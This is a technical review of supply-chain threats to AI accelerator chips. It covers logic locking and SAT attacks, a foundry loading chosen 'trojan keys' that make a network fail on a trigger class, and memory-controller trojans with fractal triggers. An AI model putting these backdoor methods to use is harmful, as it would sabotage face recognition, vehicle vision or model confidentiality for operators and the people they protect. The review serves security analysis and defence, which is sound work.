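# Supply-chain threat models for neural network hardware: untrusted foundries, gray-market resale and malicious distributors

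## How an AI chip is made, sold and loaded with a model

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or a block of circuitry inside a larger chip, specialised for the arithmetic that neural networks use. Accelerators include the big graphics processors in data centres and the small units in phones and cars that recognise faces or traffic signs. Most research on attacks against neural networks concerns attacks on the model, such as poisoning the training data or tampering with the weights, the learned numbers that determine what a network does. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In a supply-chain threat model for hardware, the attacker is one of the parties that handle the chip before its user switches it on. This attacker can alter the circuit that multiplies the weights, so the network can give wrong answers even when the weights are exactly the ones the user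 chose. Defences that check the model or its inputs do not help much in that case because they assume that the hardware is trustworthy, as Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evil from Within*.

Many parties handle an accelerator because most companies that design these chips are fabless, meaning they own no factories. NVIDIA, the largest of them, names some of its suppliers in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). TSMC and Samsung produce the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. Server makers such as Dell, Hewlett Packard and SuperMicro then build the packaged modules into full servers and racks, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

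### From design to tested chip

The designer describes the circuit in a hardware description language but seldom writes all of the description. Outside vendors sell ready-made blocks called IP (intellectual property) cores, and the accelerator may itself be one of these blocks inside a larger chip. A vendor may see little of the design beyond its own block, but anything malicious in that block ends up in every chip that contains it.

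Software then turns the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. The designer, or an outside design house, arranges the gates geometrically to produce a layout file, often in GDSII format, that holds the shapes for every layer of the chip. Up to this point, a rogue employee or someone who intercepts the files as they pass between companies could change the design.

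The layout file goes to the foundry, the contract factory that fabricates the chip. Zhong and Guin (2022) explain in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* that a foundry can reconstruct the complete netlist from this file. The foundry can therefore read the design and add gates to it. It can also make more wafers than the customer ordered and sell the surplus, which is called overproduction. Researchers call a foundry "untrusted" when they assume, for the sake of analysis, that it might be malicious. The term accuses no particular firm. NVIDIA expresses a milder concern, that depending on outside manufacturers and testers "reduces our control over product quantity and quality". This is ordinary commercial language, but overproduction and tampering would affect the same two things.

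A packaging firm cuts up the wafers and mounts the chips. A test house then applies known inputs to each chip and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so testers hold a set of correct input-output pairs. They may also have access to the scan chain, extra wiring that lets an engineer set and read the chip's internal registers. NVIDIA uses the same contractors for assembly, testing and packaging, so one company can fill several roles that a supply-chain diagram shows as separate.

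The analyst chooses how much to trust each party. *ScanSAT* (2019) treats the foundry, the outsourced assembly and test firm, and the end user as untrusted. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues instead assess each stage separately in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST. They argue that an attacker can add a malicious circuit only before packaging, during design, integration (when someone combines the blocks into one chip) or manufacturing. A corrupt test house therefore can't add one, but it can let bad chips through, so they count testing among the stages that a designer has to secure.

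### Trojans in the circuit and in the network

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. It usually has a trigger that detects some condition and a payload that acts when the condition occurs. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes a simple example in which a few added gates monitor a set of input wires and, when one rare pattern appears, route secret data to an output pin. A random test input matches an exact pattern on *n* wires with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. For 64 wires that is about one in 18 billion billion, so ordinary functional testing will almost certainly miss the trojan.

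Picking a good trigger takes knowledge of the design, and some parties have more of it than others. Rekhi and colleagues rate the severity of this threat from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the designer, integrator and manufacturer all work together. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They reason that a designer knows which internal conditions almost never occur, while a foundry has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where an inspector is more likely to find it. The scores rest on judgement rather than experiment and, as Rekhi and colleagues acknowledge, give only an ordering. They also measure collusion, which may not be necessary, since Warnecke and colleagues note that a single rogue party is often enough.

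A neural trojan is a backdoor that makes a network err on certain trigger inputs and work normally otherwise. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, give the example of a face recogniser that performs well except that it identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same person. Software attackers do this by retraining the model, but a chip can produce a similar effect by disturbing the arithmetic without changing the stored weights.

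### Locking a design against the factory

Logic locking lets a chip designer use a foundry without trusting it. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) credits the idea to Roy and colleagues. The designer adds gates whose behaviour depends on a secret key, and sends the foundry the locked design without the key. Surplus chips should then be worthless, since nobody at the factory can make them compute correctly.

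*Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2021) illustrates logic locking with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. One input receives the signal on a wire and the other receives a key bit. The signal passes unchanged if the key bit is 0 and flips if it is 1.

Suppose such a gate is placed between the AND and the OR in a small circuit that computes (*a* AND *b*) OR *c*. With the correct key bit, 0, the circuit gives the right output for all eight possible inputs. With the wrong key bit, 1, the OR gate receives the opposite of *a* AND *b*. The output is then wrong for the four inputs where *c* is 0, but it is still right when *c* is 1, because the OR gate then outputs 1 anyway.

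A locked chip that is wrong half the time is hard to sell, but frequent errors also help an attacker find the key. An attacker who has the locked netlist and an oracle chip, which is a correctly unlocked chip perhaps bought on the open market, can run a SAT attack. A solver program looks for an input on which two candidate keys disagree, the attacker gives that input to the oracle chip, and the solver discards every key that produces a different output. The attacker repeats these steps with new inputs. In a worked example by Zhong and Guin with a three-bit key, the first query eliminates four of the eight keys, and three queries are enough to find the right one. They found that the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the key, even though the number of possible keys doubles with every added bit.

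Designers responded with locks in which a wrong key corrupts as few outputs as possible. In SARLock, for example, each wrong key corrupts the output for a single input pattern. A toy version is an AND gate with a two-bit key, where the correct key is 10.

| Key loaded | Input 00 | Input 01 | Input 10 | Input 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | **1 (wrong)** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | **1 (wrong)** | 0 | 1 |
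| 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0 (wrong)** |

Each query to the oracle chip now rules out at most one wrong key, so with a long key the search takes impossibly long. (Attackers have found other ways in. Zhong and Guin show that a related scheme, Anti-SAT, falls to a single query under certain restrictions on the key.)

The drawback of this protection is that a chip with a wrong key still gives the right output for most inputs. Xu and colleagues give the error rate for SARLock and Anti-SAT as 1/2ᵏ for a key of *k* bits, which is one input in four in the table above and a tiny fraction for any key of realistic length. This seems a weak obstacle to someone who wants to sell unlicensed chips. The table also shows that which input goes wrong depends on which wrong key is in the chip. In Xu and colleagues' attack, a foundry uses this by deliberately picking a wrong key, a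 "trojan key", whose errors act as a neural trojan.

After fabrication, the foundry returns the locked chips to the designer, who connects a tamper-proof memory containing the key to the key inputs. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (2021) calls this step activation. Rekhi and colleagues place it in a stage they call provisioning, which follows testing. The foundry doesn't return overproduced chips to the designer, so it must load some key itself if it wants them to run.

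The claim that nobody can insert a trojan after packaging holds for added gates, but late loading of the key complicates it. Someone can load a wrong key after the hardware is finished and has passed its tests, which changes what the chip computes without adding any gates.

### Distribution and the gray market

Activated chips go to server and device makers, either directly or through distributors. NVIDIA tells its investors that a significant amount of its revenue comes from a limited number of partners and distributors. A server contains thousands of other components, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* describes this part of the chain as much harder to trace than the earlier parts.

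The firms at this end of the supply chain hold finished chips, so they cannot redraw the circuit, but they can substitute one chip for another or change the firmware, the low-level software stored on a device. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), which deals with microcontrollers (small general-purpose processors), considers firmware tampering most plausible during programming, repair and refurbishment. Technicians rewrite firmware at those points for legitimate reasons, so one more change does not stand out. The same presumably applies to accelerators that go through a repair shop. Discarded chips can also re-enter the supply chain when someone recycles them into new hardware.

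Some chips are sold on the gray market, which means outside the channels that the manufacturer has authorised. The term describes the sales route, so the chips themselves may be genuine, as when a company buys accelerators properly and resells them through an unauthorised broker. A counterfeit is a part sold as something it is not, such as a slow chip with a faster chip's number printed on it, and it is still a counterfeit if an authorised dealer sells it by mistake. Stolen chips are usually genuine, but the seller does not own them.

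These categories overlap, and overproduced chips are hard to classify. They are made on the same production line and from the same masks as legitimate chips, so a laboratory might find no physical difference. One could still reasonably call them counterfeits, because the designer never agreed to their manufacture or sale. Whatever they are called, the designer has no record of selling them.

### The model arrives separately

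After these steps, the accelerator usually has no neural network on it. Warnecke and colleagues observe that chips like Google's TPU and Apple's Neural Engine are designed and built without reference to the exact models they will run, and that the trained model usually does not exist when the hardware is being made. A different company often supplies the model. Even when one company provides both, as Google can, the chip is made first and runs many models over its life.

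Custom accelerators are a partial exception. Xu and colleagues point out that engineers optimise them for particular network architectures, so a foundry might learn something about the intended network's structure from the layout, though it would still lack the weights.

Whoever deploys the model puts it on a cloud server, the organisation's own machines or a small device in the field. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, add that this step often involves converting the model to another format or reducing the precision of its weights so that it fits the hardware. The person doing this typically has white-box access, which means they can see the model's structure and weights. A customer who queries a cloud service has only black-box access, which means they can see only the inputs they send and the outputs they receive, and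 have to infer the rest. A foundry normally starts with neither kind of access, though it may know the position of every transistor on the chip.

*AI inference cast in silicon*, from heise online, describes one exception, the HC1, a Taalas chip with one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, largely hardwired into the silicon. The chip can run no other model, though limited fine-tuning remains possible. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) considers another exception, in which a supplier designs a language model and its accelerator together and may have access to both.

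With most accelerators, a tampered chip cannot misclassify anything until a working model runs on it, and the attacker often has no model to load. Xu and colleagues name three parties who could load one: the customer, the attacker before a gray-market sale, or a distributor or test facility in the supply chain.

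## The foundry that sells surplus chips with a chosen wrong key

Research on logic locking usually assumes that the attacker is a pirate foundry that works out the key and sells surplus chips. In Xu and colleagues' threat model, the foundry also overproduces chips, but its aim is to get accelerators with a backdoor into other people's products. It loads the surplus chips with a trojan key that makes a network fail on one kind of input, and sells them. The attacker later sets off the backdoor with a trigger input, perhaps to get past a face recognition system or to make a self-driving car misread a traffic sign.

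One advantage of choosing a wrong key over adding a hardware trojan to the layout is that the surplus chips contain exactly the gates that the designer drew. Someone who compares them with the design under a microscope will find nothing extra, because the only difference is in the contents of a small memory.

The drawback is a cruder trigger. A software attacker can retrain a model to react to almost anything, like the sunglasses in the earlier example. The foundry can't change the weights, so it has to exploit features the network already responds to, and its trigger is a whole class of inputs, such as every picture of a frog.

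### What the foundry needs

Two of the attacker's assumed means are standard in the field, and Xu and colleagues add a third:

- The foundry has the locked netlist.
- It has an oracle chip whose scan chain still works, which gives it direct access to the locked circuit inside.
- Someone can load a working model onto the surplus chips. The attacker can't modify this model and, according to Xu and colleagues, doesn't need to see its weights.

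They also say that the attacker has no training data, but their search for a trojan key needs example inputs, at least from the trigger class. This is probably a small gap, since pictures of cars or faces are easy to collect, but they don't explain which images they used for the search.

### Why locks that resist key recovery make few errors

Locks resist the SAT attack by making wrong keys cause errors only rarely. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* quantifies this trade-off between resistance and error rate. If an average input exposes a share γ of the wrong keys, each query removes at most about that share, so the attack needs roughly 1/γ queries or more.

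The same γ is also the share of inputs that an average wrong key corrupts. In a table with a row for each wrong key, a column for each input and a cross wherever the output is wrong, both averages equal the number of crosses divided by the number of cells. The formula gives about 100 queries if wrong keys corrupt one input in a hundred, and about four billion if they corrupt one in four billion.

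(The formula is a rule of thumb. In the AND-gate lock with a two-bit key described earlier, each wrong key corrupts one input in four, which suggests four queries. Three are enough, because the solver never wastes a query on the input that no wrong key corrupts.)

Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL) lets the designer set this trade-off directly. The designer picks *c* input patterns to protect, each specified by *k* bits. A wrong key corrupts a fraction *c*/2ᵏ of all inputs, and a SAT attack finds the key within *q* queries with a probability of about *qc*/2ᵏ. Doubling the number of protected patterns doubles the errors on a pirated chip but also doubles the attacker's chance of finding the key.

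Logic locking protects neural network hardware less well because neural networks tolerate small errors. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking* simulates an 80386 processor with an SFLL-locked multiplier running image classifiers under an approximately correct key. The most error-tolerant classifiers lost a visible amount of accuracy only when the lock was weak enough to break with roughly 1,000 queries, which takes minutes. A pirate may therefore not need the correct key. *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking* (2019) describes an attack called AppSAT that stops early and returns a key that is right on nearly all inputs. *Late Breaking Results* (2024) questions whether an attacker needs the one correct key and presents attacks that run up to 99.6% faster when they drop that requirement.

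The foundry that Xu and colleagues describe can sell surplus chips with a wrong key because such chips still run a network well enough. A chip with a wrong key behaves much like one with a rarely triggered hardware trojan. *TroLL* (2023) uses this resemblance to design new hardware trojans modeled on SAT-resistant locks.

### Training the key

A neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. Xu and colleagues represent the lock as an extra function inside one neuron. This function has no effect when the key is correct, but a wrong key makes it distort a narrow band of values whose location depends on the key.

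Suppose a neuron in a face recogniser outputs between 0 and 3 for most people but about 7 for one employee. A key that places the band around 7 disturbs the neuron whenever that employee appears, but for almost no one else. If the neuron affects the final answer enough, the system misidentifies the employee.

To find such a key, the attacker treats it as one more weight in the network, and the only one that training may change:

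*k*\* = arg minₖ *L*(*F*(*U*; *W*, *k*), *Y*), with *W* fixed

*F* is the network with its weights *W*, *U* is a set of inputs, and *Y* is the labels the attacker wants the network to give those inputs. *L* is the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from those labels. Ordinary training would adjust *W* to fit true labels, but here the labels for the trigger class are false. They are random if the attacker will accept any wrong answer (an untargeted attack), or a single chosen class if the attacker wants a specific mistake (a targeted attack).

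### What the simulations found

Xu and colleagues simulated the lock in software and made no chips. They used three networks: a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and two image classifiers, ResNet18 and ResNeXt29, that sort small pictures from the CIFAR10 dataset into ten classes. In each network they locked one randomly chosen neuron and looked for a key that would spoil class 1 or class 6, which are cars and frogs in CIFAR10's usual numbering.

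The table below gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The averages over the other nine classes are calculated from Xu and colleagues' published figures for each class.

| Network | Trigger class | Change on trigger class | Average change on other classes | Worst change on another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1 | −37.4 | −3.1 | −22.0 |
| MLP | 6 | −41.9 | +0.1 | −7.4 |
| ResNet18 | 1 | −50.6 | −2.4 | −7.5 |
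| ResNet18 | 6 | −65.0 | −1.5 | −4.9 |
| ResNeXt29 | 1 | −69.5 | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| ResNeXt29 | 6 | −78.6 | −1.7 | −5.9 |

The abstract reports a 74% decrease in accuracy on trigger inputs and a 1.7% loss on others. The 74 is the average of the last two rows, 69.5 and 78.6, so it is a drop in percentage points for one network and two trigger classes. That is a big effect for a single neuron, but each row comes from a random choice of neuron, and Xu and colleagues don't report how much the result varies between neurons.

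Outside the trigger class, the two CIFAR10 networks lose the most accuracy on trucks and aeroplanes when cars are the trigger, and on deer or cats when frogs are the trigger. Presumably the locked neuron responds to features that these classes share with the trigger class.

The MLP results are harder to trust. When 6 was the trigger class, accuracy on the digit 9 rose by 14.3 points, so the untampered network must have misread at least one in seven 9s. That is poor for a dataset as easy as MNIST.

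The targeted attack mostly failed when Xu and colleagues tried it on ResNet18 with two trigger classes and two target classes. Compared with the untargeted attack, the share of trigger images classified as the target class changed by +0.1, +1.9, −0.1 and +2.7 percentage points, an average gain of 1.15 points. They say this is because the attacker controls when the error occurs but not how large it is.

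This matters for the paper's main example, in which the compromised chip mistakes one person for another and opens a door. The experiments support only a weaker attack, in which the system often fails to recognise someone. Even that attack is unreliable, since ResNet18 still classified 47% of the cars and 32% of the frogs correctly under the untargeted keys. It might be more useful for evading a watchlist than for opening a locked door.

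In a real accelerator, one circuit does the work of many neurons, so a wrong key disturbs all of them. Xu and colleagues tested this with up to five neurons per locked circuit in the CIFAR10 networks and two in the MLP. ResNeXt29 gave the same 74 and 1.7 as before, while the smaller networks made more mistakes on the other classes. Five is still a small number for hardware that constantly reuses its circuits. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are shallow, and they expect that in deeper ones any single neuron would matter less but one key would influence more of them.

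### Can the foundry train the key without the weights?

Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacker doesn't need to know the weights, which stay frozen during the search. They suggest that the attacker can train the key by backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, while reading each neuron's inputs and outputs through the scan chain.

This argument overlooks that the attacker may need to know a weight even if it is frozen. To adjust the key, the attacker has to know how the loss would change if the locked neuron's output changed. Backpropagation calculates this by working backwards from the final answer and multiplying by the weights of each layer on the way, as the equations in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) show. *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019) states that each neuron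 needs "precise knowledge of all of its downstream synapses".

Suppose the locked neuron outputs 2, a neighbour outputs 3, and the next neuron receives a weighted total of 12. The weights could be 3 for the locked neuron and 2 for its neighbour, since 2×3 + 3×2 = 12. They could also be 0 and 4, in which case an error in the locked neuron has no effect. An attacker who sees these values only once can't tell which pair of weights is correct.

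A second input determines the weights. If it makes the two neurons output 1 and 3 and the total is 9, the weights must be 3 and 2. With enough inputs, someone who can read every neuron can work out every weight that matters. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a related method that recovers a neuron's weights, up to a scaling factor, by monitoring its state. Full scan access to a chip with the model on it therefore comes close to white-box access.

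The attacker could also do without backpropagation by running the network with two slightly different keys, comparing the losses and moving towards the better key. *DeepZero* (2023) uses this kind of estimate, called a finite difference, to train whole networks from queries alone. This takes many queries when there are many weights to adjust, but here the key is the only unknown. Xu and colleagues are therefore probably right that the attacker can manage without the weights, though not for the reason they give.

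Two practical problems remain. Training adjusts continuous values, but a key is a string of bits, and the paper doesn't describe how to convert one to the other. The foundry also can't try out keys on the oracle chip, which has the correct key in tamper-proof memory. It would have to use its own surplus chips or a simulation, and either way it needs the model, or something close to it, before it sells the chips.

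### Do commercial chips leave the scan chain open?

An oracle chip from the open market is of little use to this attacker if its scan chain no longer works. Xu and colleagues' paper assumes the scan chain is open. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*, an earlier paper that shares an author, Michael Zuzak, considers an attacker who reads a locked circuit's inputs through the scan chain. It doesn't count this as an immediate threat, partly because the designer can "simply burn the scan chain" before selling activated chips.

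Most of the field does the same. *DynUnlock* (2020) states that all the successful attacks on logic locking rely on scan access, and *SeqL* (2020) argues that securing the scan chain could make a lock secure.

Burning the scan chain also removes a tool for diagnosing faulty chips, so designers have looked for compromises. One is to scramble the scan chain with its own key. *ScanSAT* breaks this by modelling the scrambled chain as a locked circuit and running a SAT attack on it, and *DynUnlock* defeats versions in which the scrambling key keeps changing. *On Designing Secure and Robust Scan Chain for Protecting Obfuscated Logic* (2020) proposes a design that lets an untrusted foundry test for manufacturing faults without access to the chain. None of these papers records what the makers of AI accelerators do, so it is hard to say how realistic the assumption is for them.

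The foundry may also be able to probe signals inside a working chip, using the laboratories that foundries run for failure analysis. Research on logic locking generally rules this out on the grounds that shielding can prevent it, but a foundry is better placed than anyone to try. Probing could also reveal the correct key, since a locked chip keeps its key in registers while it runs. An ordinary pirate would stop once it had the correct key, but Xu and colleagues' attacker would continue because it wants a wrong one.

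### How wide is the band of errors?

The simulated lock causes a large error for "a small set of nearby input values". Xu and colleagues don't report the width of this range or the size of the error, and the result depends heavily on both.

Suppose the locked circuit handles 16-bit numbers, which can take 65,536 values. A SARLock-style lock that checks all 16 bits corrupts exactly one of these values for each wrong key. To corrupt the results for most pictures of cars, the neuron would have to produce that value for most of them, which is unlikely because the pictures differ.

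If the lock checks only the top eight bits, each wrong key corrupts a band of 256 neighbouring values, and the pictures of cars might plausibly fall within it. But that leaves only 255 wrong keys, so a SAT attack needs at most 255 queries. A careful designer would probably reject a lock that errs widely enough to make a good trojan, because it would be too easy to break. With a long key and an error rate of 1/2ᵏ, the effect could be much weaker than the 74 points in the simulation.

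However, the values inside a network aren't spread evenly, so an error on a single common value can do a lot of damage. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking* proposes a lock called Strong Anti-SAT that relies on this. The designer picks a few values that are critical to the application, and every wrong key corrupts at least one of them. In the basic version, with *n* input bits and *m* such values, a SAT attack still needs about (2ⁿ + *m*)/2 queries. A lock can therefore be hard to break and still cause harmful errors when the key is wrong.

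It is less clear whether a wrong key can also harm only one class. The lock is meant to make pirated chips useless, and corrupting values that the whole network uses would presumably hurt every class. In SFLL, too, most wrong keys corrupt the patterns that the designer chose to protect, so the attacker has less control over where the errors occur. Xu and colleagues tested neither and list other families of locks as future work.

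### Trojan keys after 2023

Follow-up work has moved from neural accelerators to processors and encryption circuits. Xu and colleagues did not test a real chip, but Reimann, Madhukumar Variyar and colleagues (2024) did in *Exploiting the Lock*. They used the MiG-V, the first commercially available processor with logic locking, flipping each of the 1,024 bits of its key in turn and running four cryptographic programs each time.

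Many of the bit flips stopped the processor from working properly, and two made it leak an encryption key. In the worse of those two cases, the processor still boots normally but runs AND in place of OR. The encryption program, ChaCha, scrambles data by cutting numbers into two pieces, shifting them and joining them with OR. The pieces don't overlap, so joining them with AND gives zero. The scrambling then fails, and if the message is all zeros, the program outputs the encryption key.

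The MiG-V's lock uses XOR gates and produces many errors under a wrong key, unlike the SAT-resistant locks that Xu and colleagues had in mind. A trojan key evidently doesn't require a lock with rare errors. An attacker needs only one useful wrong key, though most wrong keys for such a lock are useless.

The test board lets its user overwrite the key, but Reimann and colleagues expect a high-security product to forbid this. For that case they designed a hardware trojan that swaps the key while the chip is running. They tested it on a programmable chip, where it used less than half a percent more of the logic. The trojan requires extra gates, which Xu and colleagues' foundry avoids by activating the surplus chips itself.

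In *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality*, Reimann, Rezunov and colleagues (2025) applied three kinds of lock to five cryptographic circuits and used a chip-testing tool to search automatically for wrong keys that would carry secret bits to an output. A single wrong key could expose over 70% of an encryption key, and all of it if the attacker also controlled the circuit's other inputs. They say the same idea applies to the weights of a neural network. A trojan key might therefore let an attacker steal a model as well as sabotage it, but they didn't test that.

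As a defence, *Exploiting the Lock* suggests checking each locked design for new paths that could leak secrets, and locking it again if there are any. This wouldn't stop a trojan key that causes misclassification, because a lock should produce wrong outputs under a wrong key. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines locking with a hardened layout to keep a foundry from inserting trojans, but this doesn't help if the foundry inserts nothing.

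A more direct defence is to make the chip refuse keys that the designer hasn't approved. In Roy and colleagues' original locking scheme, the chip verifies the designer's digital signature before it accepts a key. A foundry could remove this check only by altering the circuit, and the surplus chips would then no longer match the design. Xu and colleagues don't consider locks of this kind.

### The three routes as Xu and colleagues list them

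Xu and colleagues describe each route for loading the model in a single line, with a couple of examples. The route makes no difference in their experiments, because a simulation starts with the model already loaded.

| Who loads the model | When | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | After receiving the chip | Machine learning as a service; purchase of a licensed model |
| The attacker | Before a gray-market sale | A model recovered from a black-box oracle chip; a model to which the attacker has white-box access |
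| A distributor or test facility | On the way from the foundry to the user | A malicious test facility; a distributor that buys the compromised chips |

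## When the customer loads the model: cloud services and licensed models

If the customer loads the model, the attacker only has to get tampered chips into the customer's hands. Xu and colleagues give two examples, machine learning as a service and buying a licensed model, which differ a good deal in how much an attacker can find out beforehand.

### The cloud provider and the licensee

In machine learning as a service, a cloud provider buys accelerators and runs models on them for customers over the internet. (*A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) instead applies the term to companies that train a model for someone else.) The provider owns the chips but often not the models. The AI company Anthropic, for example, gets NVIDIA computing capacity through AWS, Azure, CoreWeave and others, according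 to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*. A tampered chip in the provider's data centre could harm the provider, the model's owner and anyone who relies on the model's answers.

The provider or its customer picks the model long after the chip was made and can replace it at any time. An attacker can still learn something about the model in advance, either by downloading its weights or, if they are secret, through black-box access alone.

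In both cases the attacker doesn't know which chip will handle a request. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 chips are bad and requests go to chips at random. Each request has a 0.1% chance of reaching a bad chip, so the attacker needs about 693 requests for a 50% chance of reaching one. Large models run on several chips at once. If they run on groups of eight and each bad chip is in a different group, the chance per request rises to 0.8% and the attacker needs only 87 requests. Someone who can upload the same picture repeatedly can easily send that many, but these odds are little help to an attacker who needs one error at the moment they walk past a camera.

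In the licensed case, a firm buys a trained model, such as a face recogniser for its office door, and loads it onto its own device. The victims are the firm and the people the door protects. The firm picks the model when it sets up the device or later, and may keep it for years.

This is probably the better situation for the attacker. A vendor that sells one model to many firms may also sell it to the attacker, who can then experiment on a private copy. The door also has only one device, so the attacker knows which chip will process the trigger input. The attacker can't easily find out which firms will end up with tampered chips, which model each will license, or whose faces they will enrol.

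### A chip corrupted before anyone has chosen its model

This route is difficult mainly because the attacker has to corrupt the chip before knowing which model it will run. The foundry fits a trojan key to one network. In the earlier example, the key targets a neuron that outputs about 7 for one employee. In a different model, the neuron that runs on the same circuit might output 7 for a third of all faces, and the door would often fail. If it never output 7, the backdoor would do nothing.

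An update to the same model could have a similar effect. In their three experiments, Xu and colleagues fit each key to a trained network and measure the damage on that same network, so their results don't show whether a key still works after retraining. A light update might leave most neurons doing roughly what they did before. If the vendor retrains from scratch, there is no reason to expect a given neuron to respond to the same feature as before.

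The vendor could even reorder the neurons in a layer without retraining, because the network gives exactly the same answers when neurons swap places along with their weights. If the locked circuit handles only one position in the layer, a vendor that shuffles the neurons before each release would probably break the backdoor by accident. Shuffling wouldn't help if one circuit handles the whole layer, but then the key disturbs every neuron in it, which makes a selective backdoor harder to build.

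An attacker who doesn't know which network the customer will load might program the trojan after the chip is sold. Before Xu and colleagues' paper, researchers had mostly either assumed that the attacker knows the network or looked for a part of the chip that works the same way for every network.

### Attackers who know the network

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) presents itself as the first work on hardware trojans in neural networks. It assumes that the designer may hard-wire the network's weights into the chip to make it faster and save power. Anyone who handles the design can then read the architecture and all the weights, but not the training or test data. The customer doesn't load the model in this case, but it still shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the model.

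The attacker picks a trigger picture, runs it through the network up to some layer and records the values there. The attacker then calculates which neurons in that layer most influence the network's answer, and changes as few of them as possible to flip that answer. The trojan's trigger detects the recorded values, and its payload makes the same changes.

Clements and Lao simulated this with two seven-layer image classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR10. According to the detailed results for the MNIST network, altering 0.03% of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth layer, or about two neurons, was enough for an attack that accepts any wrong answer. Forcing a specified class took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons, although the abstract gives 0.03% for this attack. None of the attacks changed any predictions on the test pictures.

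This is far more precise than a trojan key, but Clements and Lao only sketched the circuits. Their trigger detects the internal values that one picture produces, and a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. A real trigger would need some tolerance, and they didn't test how much it could have before ordinary pictures set it off. If the customer could load a new model, the recorded values and the planned changes would be useless.

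Odetola and colleagues assume an attacker with similar knowledge in a more common setting. The attacker works for a contractor that puts a trained network onto a chip, and so receives the architecture, the weights and some images for checking the result. The trojan waits until one layer produces an unusually large or small value, then replaces the next image with a stored one. It triggered on 20 of 1,000 images and increased logic use by about 1% in one design and 2% in the other.

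This trojan needs no special picture to trigger it, but the attacker can't choose whose picture it replaces. Its 2% trigger rate is also high enough that a customer who tries 100 pictures has an 87% chance of setting it off at least once, though one wrong answer may not look suspicious in a network that makes mistakes anyway.

Recent work has returned to attackers who know the model. *HAMLOCK* (2025), on image classifiers, and *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, on language models, both assume that the customer hands the model to a malicious hardware supplier.

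### A trojan in the memory controller

In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), Zhao, Hu and colleagues called the earlier threat models "impractical" because they gave the attacker access to the model, the hardware and the toolchain, the software that prepares a model for a particular chip. They put their trojan in the memory controller, which moves data between the accelerator and its memory chips. Designers can buy this controller as an IP core. In their threat model, the attacker is the core's vendor, who therefore doesn't need surplus chips or a gray market.

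That first version could only lower a network's accuracy. In *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added an attack that makes the network give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker, and tested the whole design more thoroughly.

The trojan must first find the input picture in the controller's stream of unlabelled data, where it makes up less than 1% of what the controller reads. But many image classifiers end with a layer that has many weights and very few outputs, so the chip reads a lot from memory and writes very little while computing it. The ratio of reads to writes then falls sharply when the chip starts on a new picture. Hu and colleagues found this drop in simulations of three accelerator designs running several families of networks.

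The trojan also has to detect the trigger picture with very little circuitry. Hu and colleagues used a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, because its small pieces resemble each other even after software crops or rotates the picture. Pieces of an ordinary photograph seldom match so well. The trojan compares pieces as they pass through the controller and activates when enough of them are similar.

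This worked almost every time after light processing and 91% of the time after heavy cropping, rotation and blurring. The simplest form of the trojan also activated on 0.02% of the 1.28 million photographs in the ImageNet dataset, or about 256. A version that makes the comparison with two different settings had no false alarms and still recognised the trigger well.

Once triggered, the trojan can corrupt the network's intermediate results by replacing some of them with zeros. Setting 30% of the values in the convolutional layers to zero cut the accuracy of the ResNet34 network by 95%. To produce a chosen wrong answer, the trojan instead blanks out part of the picture and inserts a 16-by-16-pixel patch designed in advance to push networks towards that answer.

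Hu and colleagues designed the patches on four networks. The patches succeeded more than 80% of the time on those networks and more than 60% on four others. Without the blanking, the success rate was below 2%.

The 60% figure matters most for this route because it comes from networks that weren't used to design the patches. It probably overstates what would happen in practice. The four new networks were closely related to the old ones, and all eight sorted pictures into the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. A firm's face recogniser has different classes, and an attacker can't design a patch for an employee without knowing that the employee is one of those classes. The cruder attack with zeros doesn't have this limitation.

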